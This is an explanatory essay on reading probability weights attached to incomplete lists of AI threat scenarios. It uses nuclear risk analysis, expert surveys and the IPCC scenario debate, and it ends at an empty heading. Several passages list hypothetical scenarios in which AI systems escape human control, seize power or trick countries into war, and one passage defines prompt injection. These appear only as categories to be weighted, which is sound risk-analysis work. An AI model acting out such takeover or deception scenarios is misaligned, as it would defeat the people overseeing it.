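# Interpreting probability weights on incomplete sets of AI threat scenarios

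## Scenarios, weights and incomplete lists

Researchers, companies and governments often describe the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) through a short list of threat scenarios. A threat scenario is a sequence of events that leads from a cause, such as a misused AI capability, to harm. The list almost never includes every way the harm could come about. Many analysts also give each scenario a number, or weight. Whether a weight is a probability depends on how the analyst defined it. A weight of 0.40 on a biological attack might mean that such an attack has a 40% chance of happening. It might also mean that, if one of four dangers on a list happens, there is a 40% chance that it will be the biological attack, which could still be very unlikely overall.

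Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they tried to calculate the risk of reactor accidents by listing the ways one could happen. Much of the vocabulary that AI risk analysts now use comes from that work.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each row of the answer is a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the whole set of rows:

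R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997), gives an example row in which a fire or explosion has a likelihood of 0.01% and causes $100,000 of damage and two injuries. The definition is still in use. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) adds a fourth question, about the period in which the events might happen, since the chance of an attack within one year differs from the chance within twenty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies the triplet to AI.

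Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, and they defined its scale with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, your confidence that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower is a probability of 0.632. Any other event you feel equally confident about has the same probability. This lets people assign probabilities to events that have never happened, including most of the catastrophes on AI threat lists.

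Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of nuclear accident risks, had objected that the possible scenarios are infinite and the analysis is finite, so the danger may lie in something that nobody thought of. This objection applies to any such list. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point but rejected the conclusion that reactors should not be built, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They also changed the formalism by adding to the N scenarios on the list an entry called "other", which by definition contains everything the list leaves out. Such an entry is usually called a residual category.

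Adding "other" makes the list logically complete and lets analysts ask what probability that entry should have. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that one piece of evidence is always available. No scenario in the residual category has happened yet, or analysts would have moved it onto the list. They can take account of that record using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how long the record is and how similar the future will be to the past. Years of operation at many similar reactors are fairly good evidence about the next year at one of them, but a few years of experience with AI systems that change every few months are much weaker evidence.

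*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning for the most capable AI systems, because probability theory assigns numbers to the events in a set and nobody can write out the set for these systems. This seems too strong for the residual category, "other". An analyst defines that category by exclusion, so it needs only a clear definition of the harm and of the listed scenarios. People could then tell, after a catastrophe, whether it belonged there. But the analyst still has little basis for estimating the category's probability, and even less for filling in the third part of the triplet, the consequences of events that nobody has described.

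There is also no single correct list to complete. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, noted that different methods of searching for scenarios produce different sets for the same problem. They therefore revised the definition of risk to treat the scenarios an analyst finds as approximating a "true" set that does not depend on the method.

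### Exclusive, exhaustive and conditional

A few terms from probability theory can describe the gap between a list and everything it could contain. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, give an example of adding probabilities. The probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. We can add these probabilities because the possibilities are mutually exclusive, meaning that only one can be true at a time. If we add "married", the list is also exhaustive, meaning that at least one possibility must be true. A list with both properties is a partition, and its probabilities sum to one.

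Either property can hold without the other. "Bachelor" and "widowed" are mutually exclusive but not exhaustive. "Under 40" and "over 30" are exhaustive but not mutually exclusive: every passenger fits at least one description, and a man of 35 fits both. Adding the probabilities of overlapping categories counts some people twice. The correct sum subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

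Kaplan and Garrick asked analysts to choose mutually exclusive categories for this reason, but real lists of AI threats often overlap. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) catalogs 55 threats, including "prompt injection" and "indirect prompt injection". In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions to an AI system. In the indirect form, the instructions arrive through material the system reads. For an insurer deciding what a policy covers, the two almost always occur together. A third entry, AI worms, is largely a way for indirect prompt injection to spread. The number 55 partly reflects how finely the catalog divides its subject, and adding up the entries' probabilities would overstate the total.

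A conditional probability assumes that something is true. Suppose that 40 of the 100 men on a plane are unmarried: 24 bachelors, 10 divorced and 6 widowed. Given that a man is unmarried, the probability that he is a bachelor is 24/40, or 0.60, that he is divorced 0.25, and that he is widowed 0.15. These probabilities sum to one, but a reader can't tell from them alone how many of the 100 men are unmarried. A conditional weight on a threat scenario works the same way, and might assume, for example, that a catastrophe occurs through one of the scenarios on the list.

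Coverage, written κ (the Greek letter kappa), is the probability that the harm in question, if it happens, happens through a listed scenario:

κ = P(a listed scenario causes the harm | the harm occurs)

Suppose a safety leaflet names three causes of house fires (cooking, heating and faulty wiring), and 80 of every 100 house fires have one of these causes. The leaflet's coverage is 0.8, and the other 20 fires belong to the residual category. Coverage does not depend on how many fires a town has. It also depends little on the number of causes listed, since adding ten rare causes might cover only one or two more fires in every hundred.

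### A detailed scenario and the class it represents

Coverage also depends on how broadly one reads each entry. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), writing about nuclear waste repositories, cite a widely accepted definition of a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events". Kaplan and Garrick observed that the entries in a risk analysis are categories of scenarios. Their example, "pipe break", covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage.

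At the other extreme, Carpenter and colleagues quote a scenario from the US terrorism insurance program. A car bomb containing radioactive cesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11:00 a.m. on September 19, 2023, with a light wind from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate their losses, and the detail helps them do so because losses depend on which buildings are downwind. The scenario is worthless as a forecast because its date had already passed when the insurers received the 2024 questionnaire. It is a representative scenario, meaning a detailed scenario that stands for a wider class, in this case radiological attacks on American cities.

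Adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability because each added condition rules something out. Formally, P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack on infrastructure at 3%, the probability that a criminal group is behind such an attack at 50%, the probability that such a group hits the power grid at 40%, and the probability that such an attack on the grid comes in winter at 25%. The scenario in which a criminal group hits the grid in winter then has a probability of 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.15%, which is a twentieth of the 3% for all catastrophic cyberattacks on infrastructure.

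People often judge a specific scenario more probable than a broader one that includes it, because a story with a cause is easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, although the first event includes the second. Professional forecasters made the same mistake when they put a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%, and the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%.

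A threat list's coverage depends heavily on whether a weight applies to the story or to the class. If "cyberattack on infrastructure" means only the winter story, nearly all catastrophic cyberattacks fall outside the list and coverage is low. If it means the class, coverage may be much higher, even though the wording is identical.

### Why lists of AI threats are incomplete

Even with broad categories, there are too many possibilities to model. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, has more than 1,700 entries, about 200 of them added in a single revision (*Repository Update*, 2025). Combining risk factors produces still more possibilities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) considered only cyberattacks, and their classifications of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations. They kept a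 much smaller set, dropping unrealistic pairings such as amateur hackers against well-guarded defense targets. They also warn that dividing a scenario into finer steps forces the modeler to choose specific pathways, which will miss possibilities that an expert's overall judgment might have included.

Some omissions are deliberate. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labor market. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers only catastrophic misuse, mainly through cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and part of the risk of losing control over AI systems. These choices are reasonable, but IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, includes labor market effects and risks to human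 autonomy under one of its three main headings.

Developers also have a reason to withhold some scenarios, since a detailed route to a biological weapon could help someone follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, identifies only one published set of risk models in them, xAI's, which includes five steps by which AI could help someone design a biological or chemical weapon. Outsiders can't easily tell how many scenarios the other developers have withheld and how many they never wrote.

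Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but have not occurred, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing more scenarios moves events out of the third group but doesn't directly show how many remain. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that the field has no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established classifications of attacks, and loss of control has no historical record to check a list against.

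The same workshop suggested that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on risk. An incomplete list can be read this way provided that its numbers are probabilities of the scenarios themselves, the scenarios don't overlap, and the numbers are not too high. An analyst who overestimates the listed threats, or counts one attack under two headings, can exceed the true total even with a very short list. Conditional weights that sum to one put no lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

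### A list of four threats

An invented example shows how weights relate to coverage. Suppose an analyst is studying the risk that AI contributes to a catastrophe, defined by an agreed threshold of damage, within the next ten years. The analyst lists four threat scenarios and gives each a weight: a biological attack (0.40), a cyberattack on infrastructure (0.30), loss of control over AI systems (0.20), and an AI-enabled seizure of power (0.10).

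The four scenarios overlap. An AI system beyond human control might itself attack the power grid, and two catastrophes could occur within the ten years. The analyst therefore adds two rules. Only the first catastrophe counts, and it is classified as loss of control whenever the AI system was acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Similar rules for other borderline cases make the scenarios mutually exclusive, but the list is still not exhaustive. For instance, an accidental war that begins with a faulty AI warning system would fit none of the scenarios.

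Let the weights be conditional on the catastrophe occurring through one of the four scenarios. The probability that a catastrophe, if it occurs, takes a particular listed route is then coverage times the weight, κ × wᵢ. The same four weights are compatible with any coverage above zero:

| Route, given a catastrophe | κ = 1 | κ = 0.8 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
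| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Loss of control | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Seizure of power | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Not on the list | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The weights sum to one because the analyst normalized them, that is, divided each number by the total, so the sum doesn't show that the list is complete. Suppose the analyst started with probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% for the four scenarios over the ten years. The total is 10%, and dividing by it gives weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Coverage is 1 if there is no other route to catastrophe, but 0.5 if unlisted routes add another 10%, which brings the probability of catastrophe to 20%. The weights are the same in both cases because the division uses only the listed scenarios. Starting probabilities ten times smaller would also have given the same weights.

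If the analyst removes the seizure of power from the list and normalizes again, the remaining weights become about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. They still sum to one, apart from rounding, but the list's coverage has fallen by a tenth. The weight on a biological attack has risen, although the analyst has learned nothing new about biological attacks.

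## Finding out what a published weight refers to

Published weights on threat scenarios can mean at least seven different things, and a calculation that is correct for one meaning may be wrong for another. Suppose an analyst gives two threats a weight of 0.2 each. Depending on what the analyst meant, the probability that at least one happens could be 0.4, a little less, or far less. If the weights are only scores, they don't imply any probability.

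### Probabilities and shares

In the four-threat example, the analyst started with a probability of 4% for a biological attack, 3% for a cyberattack and 10% for all four threats together. Suppose unlisted routes add another 2.5%, bringing the probability of catastrophe to 12.5%. The four threats, the unlisted routes and "no catastrophe" then form a partition.

The analyst could publish the same belief about a biological attack as three different weights. The weight is 0.04 if it is the probability of one possibility in the partition. It is 4/12.5, or 0.32, if it is a share of the risk given that a catastrophe occurs, and 4/10, or 0.40, if it is a share given that one of the four listed scenarios occurs.

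Within each version, readers can add the weights because the threats are mutually exclusive. They can also compare the weights as ratios, since a biological attack is four-thirds as likely as a cyberattack in all three versions. To convert a share into a probability, readers multiply it by the probability of the event the share assumes. They multiply 0.32 by 12.5%, the probability of any catastrophe, and 0.40 by 10%, the probability of a listed one. A reader who multiplies 0.40 by 12.5% gets 5% instead of 4%, which is a quarter too high. With coverage of 0.5, the same mistake would double the answer. This mistake is easy to make because the weights and the overall probability of catastrophe often come from different authors.

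### Weights that do not divide a total

Some weights are separate probabilities of events that can overlap. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 10% and the chance of a catastrophic blackout at 8%. An attack that shuts down the grid would count as both, so the chance of at least one is probably below 18%. The sum, 0.18, is instead the expected number of listed events that will happen.

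A weight on a representative scenario resembles a weight in numerical integration, a family of methods for estimating an average over a continuous range from a few chosen points. Losses from a cyberattack could be any amount, so an analyst can't list them all. *Reexamining Discrete Approximations* describes several shortcuts. In one, the extended Pearson–Tukey method, the analyst takes the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the range and weights them 0.185, 0.630 and 0.185. If those percentiles are losses of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, the average loss is about $25 billion:

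0.185 × 1 + 0.630 × 10 + 0.185 × 100 ≈ 25

The $100 billion loss represents a range of large losses, and its weight of 0.185 is set so that the average comes out about right. The weight isn't the probability of that loss, since the probability of losing exactly $100 billion is practically zero and the probability of losing more is 5%.

Another shortcut, often used by oil and gas companies, gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. If the losses in the example follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of very large values, this method gives an average of about $20 billion, while the true average is about $27 billion. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, tested the methods then in use on a set of standard curves and found surprisingly large differences in accuracy.

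*Discrete approximations of continuous probability distributions obtained by minimizing Cramér-von Mises-type distances* (Barbiero and Hitaj, 2022) shows how to choose the points and weights that best approximate a probability curve, but the analyst must already know the curve. Nobody has such a curve for AI catastrophes, so the weight on a representative AI scenario depends on judgments about how probable its whole class of scenarios is and how typical it is of that class. If the scenario is the worst case in its class, multiplying its damage by the weight of the class overstates the risk.

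Equal weights make sense when someone has drawn the scenarios at random. Suppose a computer model generates cyberattacks in proportion to their probability, and an analyst draws 200 of them. Each gets a weight of 1/200. If 30 of them cause blackouts, the analyst can estimate that about 15% of the attacks the model generates cause blackouts. The weight of a single attack carries no information about that attack. An analyst who instead picks four threats by hand and gives each a weight of 0.25 is expressing no view about which is likelier. Random drawing also helps only if scenarios appear in the pool in proportion to their probability. A random sample from the MIT AI Risk Repository would show how often authors write about cyberattacks, which may have little to do with how often cyberattacks will cause harm.

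Finally, a number may be a priority score, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or the percentage of experts who call a threat a top concern. Scores can rank threats, but a threat scored 4 isn't twice as likely as one scored 2.

| What the weight is | Add the weights? | Compare as ratios? | Multiply by a total risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cell in a partition | Yes | Yes | No, it is already a full probability |
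| Share given a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the probability of catastrophe |
| Share given a listed scenario | Yes | Yes | Only by the probability of a listed scenario |
| Separate probability of an event that can overlap with others | Not to get the chance of at least one | Yes | No, it is already a full probability |
| Weight of a representative scenario | Yes, if the classes don't overlap | Between classes, not between the detailed stories | Yes, by the probability of the whole range that the scenarios represent |
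| Equal weight of a randomly drawn scenario | Yes, to estimate how common a feature is | Only between groups of scenarios | Yes, by the probability of the whole pool |
| Priority score | No | No | No |

Weights on alternative models of the same hazard are a further case, since experts disagree about whether these are probabilities at all.

### Questions that identify the meaning

A reader can usually work out which row of the table applies by asking five questions:

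- What do the weights assume? They might assume that a catastrophe has occurred, that it came through a listed scenario, or that governments adopt no new policies.
- What period do they cover? This matters for shares too. Cyberattacks might make up most of the risk over the next five years and much less of it over fifty.
- Can two entries on the list both happen, or can one event count under two entries?
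- Is there a residual category, and did anyone give it a number?
- How did the authors choose the scenarios?

Researchers often choose scenarios for convenience. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, models six risks. Chin included three of them (cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) because AI companies typically test their models for the relevant capabilities, and added gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk because they have different characteristics and more people now consider them credible. These are good reasons for a study of how harm unfolds, but they don't justify giving each risk a weight of one sixth.

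Adding up the numbers is also a useful check. If the sum is above one, the entries can't be cells of a partition. A sum of exactly one is some evidence that they are, but the author may have normalized the weights.

### The 2021 survey of risk scenarios

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to divide probability among five scenarios and "other". In August 2020, they sent the survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The answers predate ChatGPT by two years, so as forecasts they are mainly of historical interest, but the survey's design is still unusually clear.

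The researchers had to assume that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. They then judged how it had happened:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world (the survey called this "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book).
- Many AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence.
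- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI in another way.

Each weight is therefore a scenario's share of the probability, given a catastrophe. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18%, with 25% for "other". The answers for "other" suggest that respondents thought the five scenarios covered about 0.75 of the probability using the mean, or 0.8 using the median. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind under "other", most of which had no public write-up.

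The medians can't be added to get a combined median. For the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves take or erode human control, the medians add up to at most 37.5%, but Clarke and colleagues got 50% when they added each person's three answers and then took the median. Means can be added, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means.

Clarke and colleagues also tried to keep the scenarios from overlapping. For example, the misuse scenario excludes misuse in an AI-driven war, and the scenario about easy-to-measure goals excludes cases that fit either of the other two AI takeover scenarios. They acknowledged some overlap remained. If a hostile AI system tricked two countries into a nuclear war, the immediate cause would be deliberate human action, as in the war scenario, but the event might also fit "Superintelligence".

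A larger difficulty is that respondents may have been dividing up different totals. The catastrophe they had to assume could be any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this could include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI system would have prevented it. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but hadn't made this clear, and one respondent remembered being unsure what to do with them. To turn the respondents' shares into probabilities, we would need an estimate of the total risk under the same broad definition. An estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would be too narrow. The definition also has no deadline, so an estimate for the next ten years might not match it either.

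The survey also illustrates how a scenario's share can change for reasons unrelated to the scenario itself. Most respondents (69%) had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues noted that these respondents may have come to think other catastrophes were more likely to happen first, without finding "Superintelligence" any less plausible.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and a quarter answered 20% or more. Respondents' confidence in their own numbers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

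### The MIT study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise with a different kind of weight. The exercise used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

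For each risk, an expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as global democratic collapse. The experts did this twice, once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risk, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity:

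| Risk | Probability of catastrophic harm | Mean severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 3.49 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 3.49 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 3.49 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 3.47 |
| False information | 12.8% | 3.44 |

The five levels of harm are meant to cover every outcome of any one risk without overlapping, so it makes sense to add the weights for "severe" and "catastrophic" harm from, say, false information. There is still a small gap between these two levels for financial losses. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the lower limit for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the upper limit for a severe one at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

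The experts estimated a separate probability of catastrophic harm for each of the 24 risks, and these events can overlap, so the probabilities aren't a partition across risks. They were above 10% for 18 risks and above 5% for the other six, which adds up to more than 210%. Taken at face value, they imply that on average more than two of the 24 risks would reach the catastrophic level within five years, but they don't determine the probability that at least one will. The headline on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, is that 18 of 24 risks carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, which a reader could easily take to mean that a catastrophe is almost certain. A footnote in the paper warns against that reading, because the experts never estimated the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

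The categories overlap because the list mixes causes with outcomes. Suppose competition leads a company to release a model too early, and a terrorist uses the model's biology capabilities to make a weapon. That catastrophe could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues write that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both of the last two categories.

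Yet their supplementary material describes the 24 categories as designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. The categories come from *The AI risk repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the MIT database. Slattery and colleagues took risks from published documents and placed each one in its most relevant category. Each entry therefore has only one place, but a future event could still fit several categories. They also observed that many existing lists of AI risks are more complete but have overlapping categories, while others are tidier but leave things out. Better definitions could help, but they may take a long time to develop. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine needed more than a century to build the shared vocabulary and reporting systems for counting harms from drugs.

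Normalizing the numbers would make them look like shares of catastrophic risk, but a catastrophe with three entries would still be counted three times. The list also has no residual category, so the study gives no estimate of how much of the risk the list covers.

Ratios between the risks' probabilities are legitimate but depend on what the experts assumed. Under business as usual, catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities is about 1.3 times as likely as from competitive dynamics. With pragmatic mitigations, the probabilities fall to 12% and 7%, and the ratio rises to about 1.7. Different groups of experts also rated different risks, so a ratio partly reflects who answered. The probabilities may all be too high, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk and rate only their own specialties may be unusually worried about those risks.

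The study also contains two kinds of priority score. One is the mean severity in the table, which averages over all five levels of harm. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics can therefore both score 3.49 even though dangerous capabilities has a clearly higher probability of catastrophe. The other score comes from a question in which all the experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. That number is almost identical to the 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm from the same risk, but it is a percentage of people. The two scores can rank the same risk very differently. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns and twentieth by severity.

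### An attempt at an exhaustive division

Some analysts try to avoid leaving out scenarios by dividing the possibilities with yes-or-no questions, because one of the two answers must be true. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI this way, such as by asking whether the technology's creators intended harm. It warns that such a division can be exhaustive but useless. For example, sorting catastrophes by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month covers every case but is uninformative.

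*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, goes further and attaches probabilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. The essay uses four two-way splits: whether competition to build AGI is intense or mild, whether capabilities then take off quickly or slowly, whether there is one AGI system or several, and whether the systems are aligned (they try to do what their operators want) or misaligned.

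The four splits produce 16 classes of catastrophe, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives each class's share of all AGI catastrophes. The class with intense competition, fast takeoff, a single system and misalignment has a share of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 13%. The essay then divides each class into catastrophes that involve loss of control and those that don't, and estimates how many of each would be unrecoverable. In total, unrecoverable catastrophes with loss of control make up 22% of AGI catastrophes, and those without it make up 23%. On this basis the essay argues that Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which AI could worsen while remaining under human control.

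The split on competition covers every case, because "mild" means anything short of a "win at all costs" strategy lasting more than a year. The split on alignment works for a single system, but if one AGI system is aligned and its rival is misaligned, the catastrophe has no obvious class. Critch and Russell similarly criticized an earlier classification for assuming that the creators of an AI system share a single intention. They added a separate type for harms with no single responsible group.

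The split on loss of control has two conflicting definitions. In the model, the second category contains every catastrophe that doesn't involve loss of control, which makes the split exhaustive. In the appendix, it contains only malicious use or misuse of AI systems under human control. An honest accident that people could have stopped but didn't would fit the first definition but not the second. One of the essay's own examples also doesn't fit the second definition, because it describes a future in which competitive pressure overwhelms humanity's ability to steer, with no misuse required. The essay keeps the categories mutually exclusive by assigning mixed cases by rule. A nuclear war that a misaligned AGI system helped to cause counts as loss of control. This is reasonable as long as the people estimating the probabilities follow the same rule.

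The estimate for a category can also leave out scenarios that the category includes by definition. A commenter pointed out that the essay ignored cyberattacks by people using AI, and its writers replied that they hadn't thought about them. Under the broader definition, these attacks belong to the category without loss of control. But the writers chose that category's probability with pandemics, nuclear war and other examples in mind, so the number may not account for cyberattacks.

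The most serious problem arises when the essay multiplies its shares by a total risk of 26%. The total comes from Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would come from an AI failure. Multiplying these gives about 17%, which the essay divides by 65%, an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, to get 26%. This division assumes that no AI catastrophe happens in worlds where AGI arrives after 2070 or never.

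The total and the shares also describe different events. The essay's categories include permanent totalitarian rule, which might not reduce the population, so the 26% leaves it out. An engineered pandemic created with an obedient AI system would reduce the population, but Metaculus forecasters may have counted it as a biological catastrophe instead of an AI failure. In that case, the total leaves out much of the essay's larger category. The essay's final figures, a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and 6.0% without it, therefore have little support. The comparison between 22% and 23% doesn't depend on the total, but it does depend on how the writers estimated a category in which they had overlooked cyberattacks.

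## Deciding whether to attach probabilities to scenarios

Some analysts prefer to publish threat scenarios without weights. Climate researchers have argued about this choice since 2000, and their main scenarios still have no probabilities attached. Whether weights are worth including depends on what people will use the scenarios for and how much anyone knows about how likely they are.

### What scenarios can do without weights

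Suppose a government has a plan for keeping hospitals open in an emergency, and officials test it against each of the four threats in the earlier example: a biological attack, a cyberattack on infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems and a seizure of power. They might find that hospitals would always use the same phone network to call in extra staff, and that this network could fail under any of the four threats. The officials can discover this weakness without knowing which threat is most likely. They can also prepare responses without knowing this, for example by deciding in advance who has the authority to shut down an AI system.

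*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic et al., 2004) describes two ways of using scenarios. In "predict-then-act", analysts estimate how probable different futures are, then rank policies by their average results. In "assess-risk-of-policy", they start with the policies and look for futures in which each one does badly. Analysts using either method might run a computer model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. Those using the first would report how often each outcome occurs. Those using the second would separate the runs in which a policy worked from those in which it failed, identify what the failures have in common, and look for cheap ways to guard against them.

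Lempert and colleagues recommend the second method under "deep uncertainty", when decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to value the results. AI risk arguably meets all three conditions. The method uses a few probabilities, but only at the end, to find how likely a bad future would have to be before another policy became the better choice. Suppose a $100 million biodefense program would prevent $20 billion of damage if a biological attack occurred. The program is worth its cost if the probability of an attack is above 0.5%, so people who disagree about whether the probability is 2% or 10% can still agree to fund it.

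Other decisions require more information about probabilities. Suppose the government can afford either the biodefense program or a $100 million program that would prevent $10 billion of damage in a cyberattack. The second program is the better choice only if a cyberattack is more than twice as likely as a biological attack, so the government needs to know at least the ratio of the two probabilities. It needs the probability itself to check a risk against a limit, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe per decade. Lempert and colleagues accept that predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can define the boundaries of a problem, or where there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once.

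Leaving out probabilities does not make a set of scenarios more complete. A policy that works in every listed scenario may still fail in an unlisted one, and the analysts' choice of models, inputs and policies is subjective whether or not they assign probabilities. Lempert and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask which plausible alternatives the analysts neglected.

### The dispute over the IPCC's scenarios

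In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. Six modeling teams built them from four storylines, each leading to a "family" of scenarios. In the A1 family, for example, economies grow very fast and poor regions catch up with rich ones. In A2, regions are more self-reliant and the world's population keeps growing. The IPCC described all 40 scenarios as equally valid and gave none of them a probability. It considered accurate prediction virtually impossible because emissions depend on population, economic growth and technology in ways that people understand poorly.

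The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers needed to know how likely severe warming was, and that if the experts who built the scenarios didn't tell them, users would supply their own probabilities with less knowledge. Almost at once, in July 2001, climate modelers who needed a probability distribution for future warming supplied their own by assuming that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) reports that users sometimes still make this assumption, or pick a few scenarios and ignore the rest.

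The IPCC may have encouraged equal weights by describing the scenarios chosen to illustrate each family as "no more or less likely than any other scenarios", which a reader could easily take to mean that they all have the same probability. But the weight each family gets depends on whether one counts families or the groups within them. The IPCC divided the A1 family into three groups, according to whether its energy came from fossil fuels, other sources or a mixture, and left the other three families as one group each. Weighting the four families equally gives A1 a weight of 1/4, while weighting the six groups equally gives it 1/2.

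In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, defended the decision to leave out probabilities. They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is likeliest, and that researchers can't derive probabilities for social developments from repeated measurements, as natural scientists do. People can also react to a forecast. A prediction of disastrous warming might lead governments to cut emissions, which would make the prediction wrong. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, give this feedback as one reason a perfect climate forecast will probably never be possible, even with a perfect climate model.

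Schneider was right about what users would do, but this doesn't show that experts' probabilities would have been any good. The argument about repeated measurements is also weaker than it looks, because a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense is a degree of confidence and doesn't require events to be repeatable. A more serious difficulty is that experts may disagree so much that an official number obscures more information than it provides. Lempert and colleagues add that decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their own values and priorities, and that people easily mistake a number in a model for a fact about the world.

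### Very high emissions and current practice

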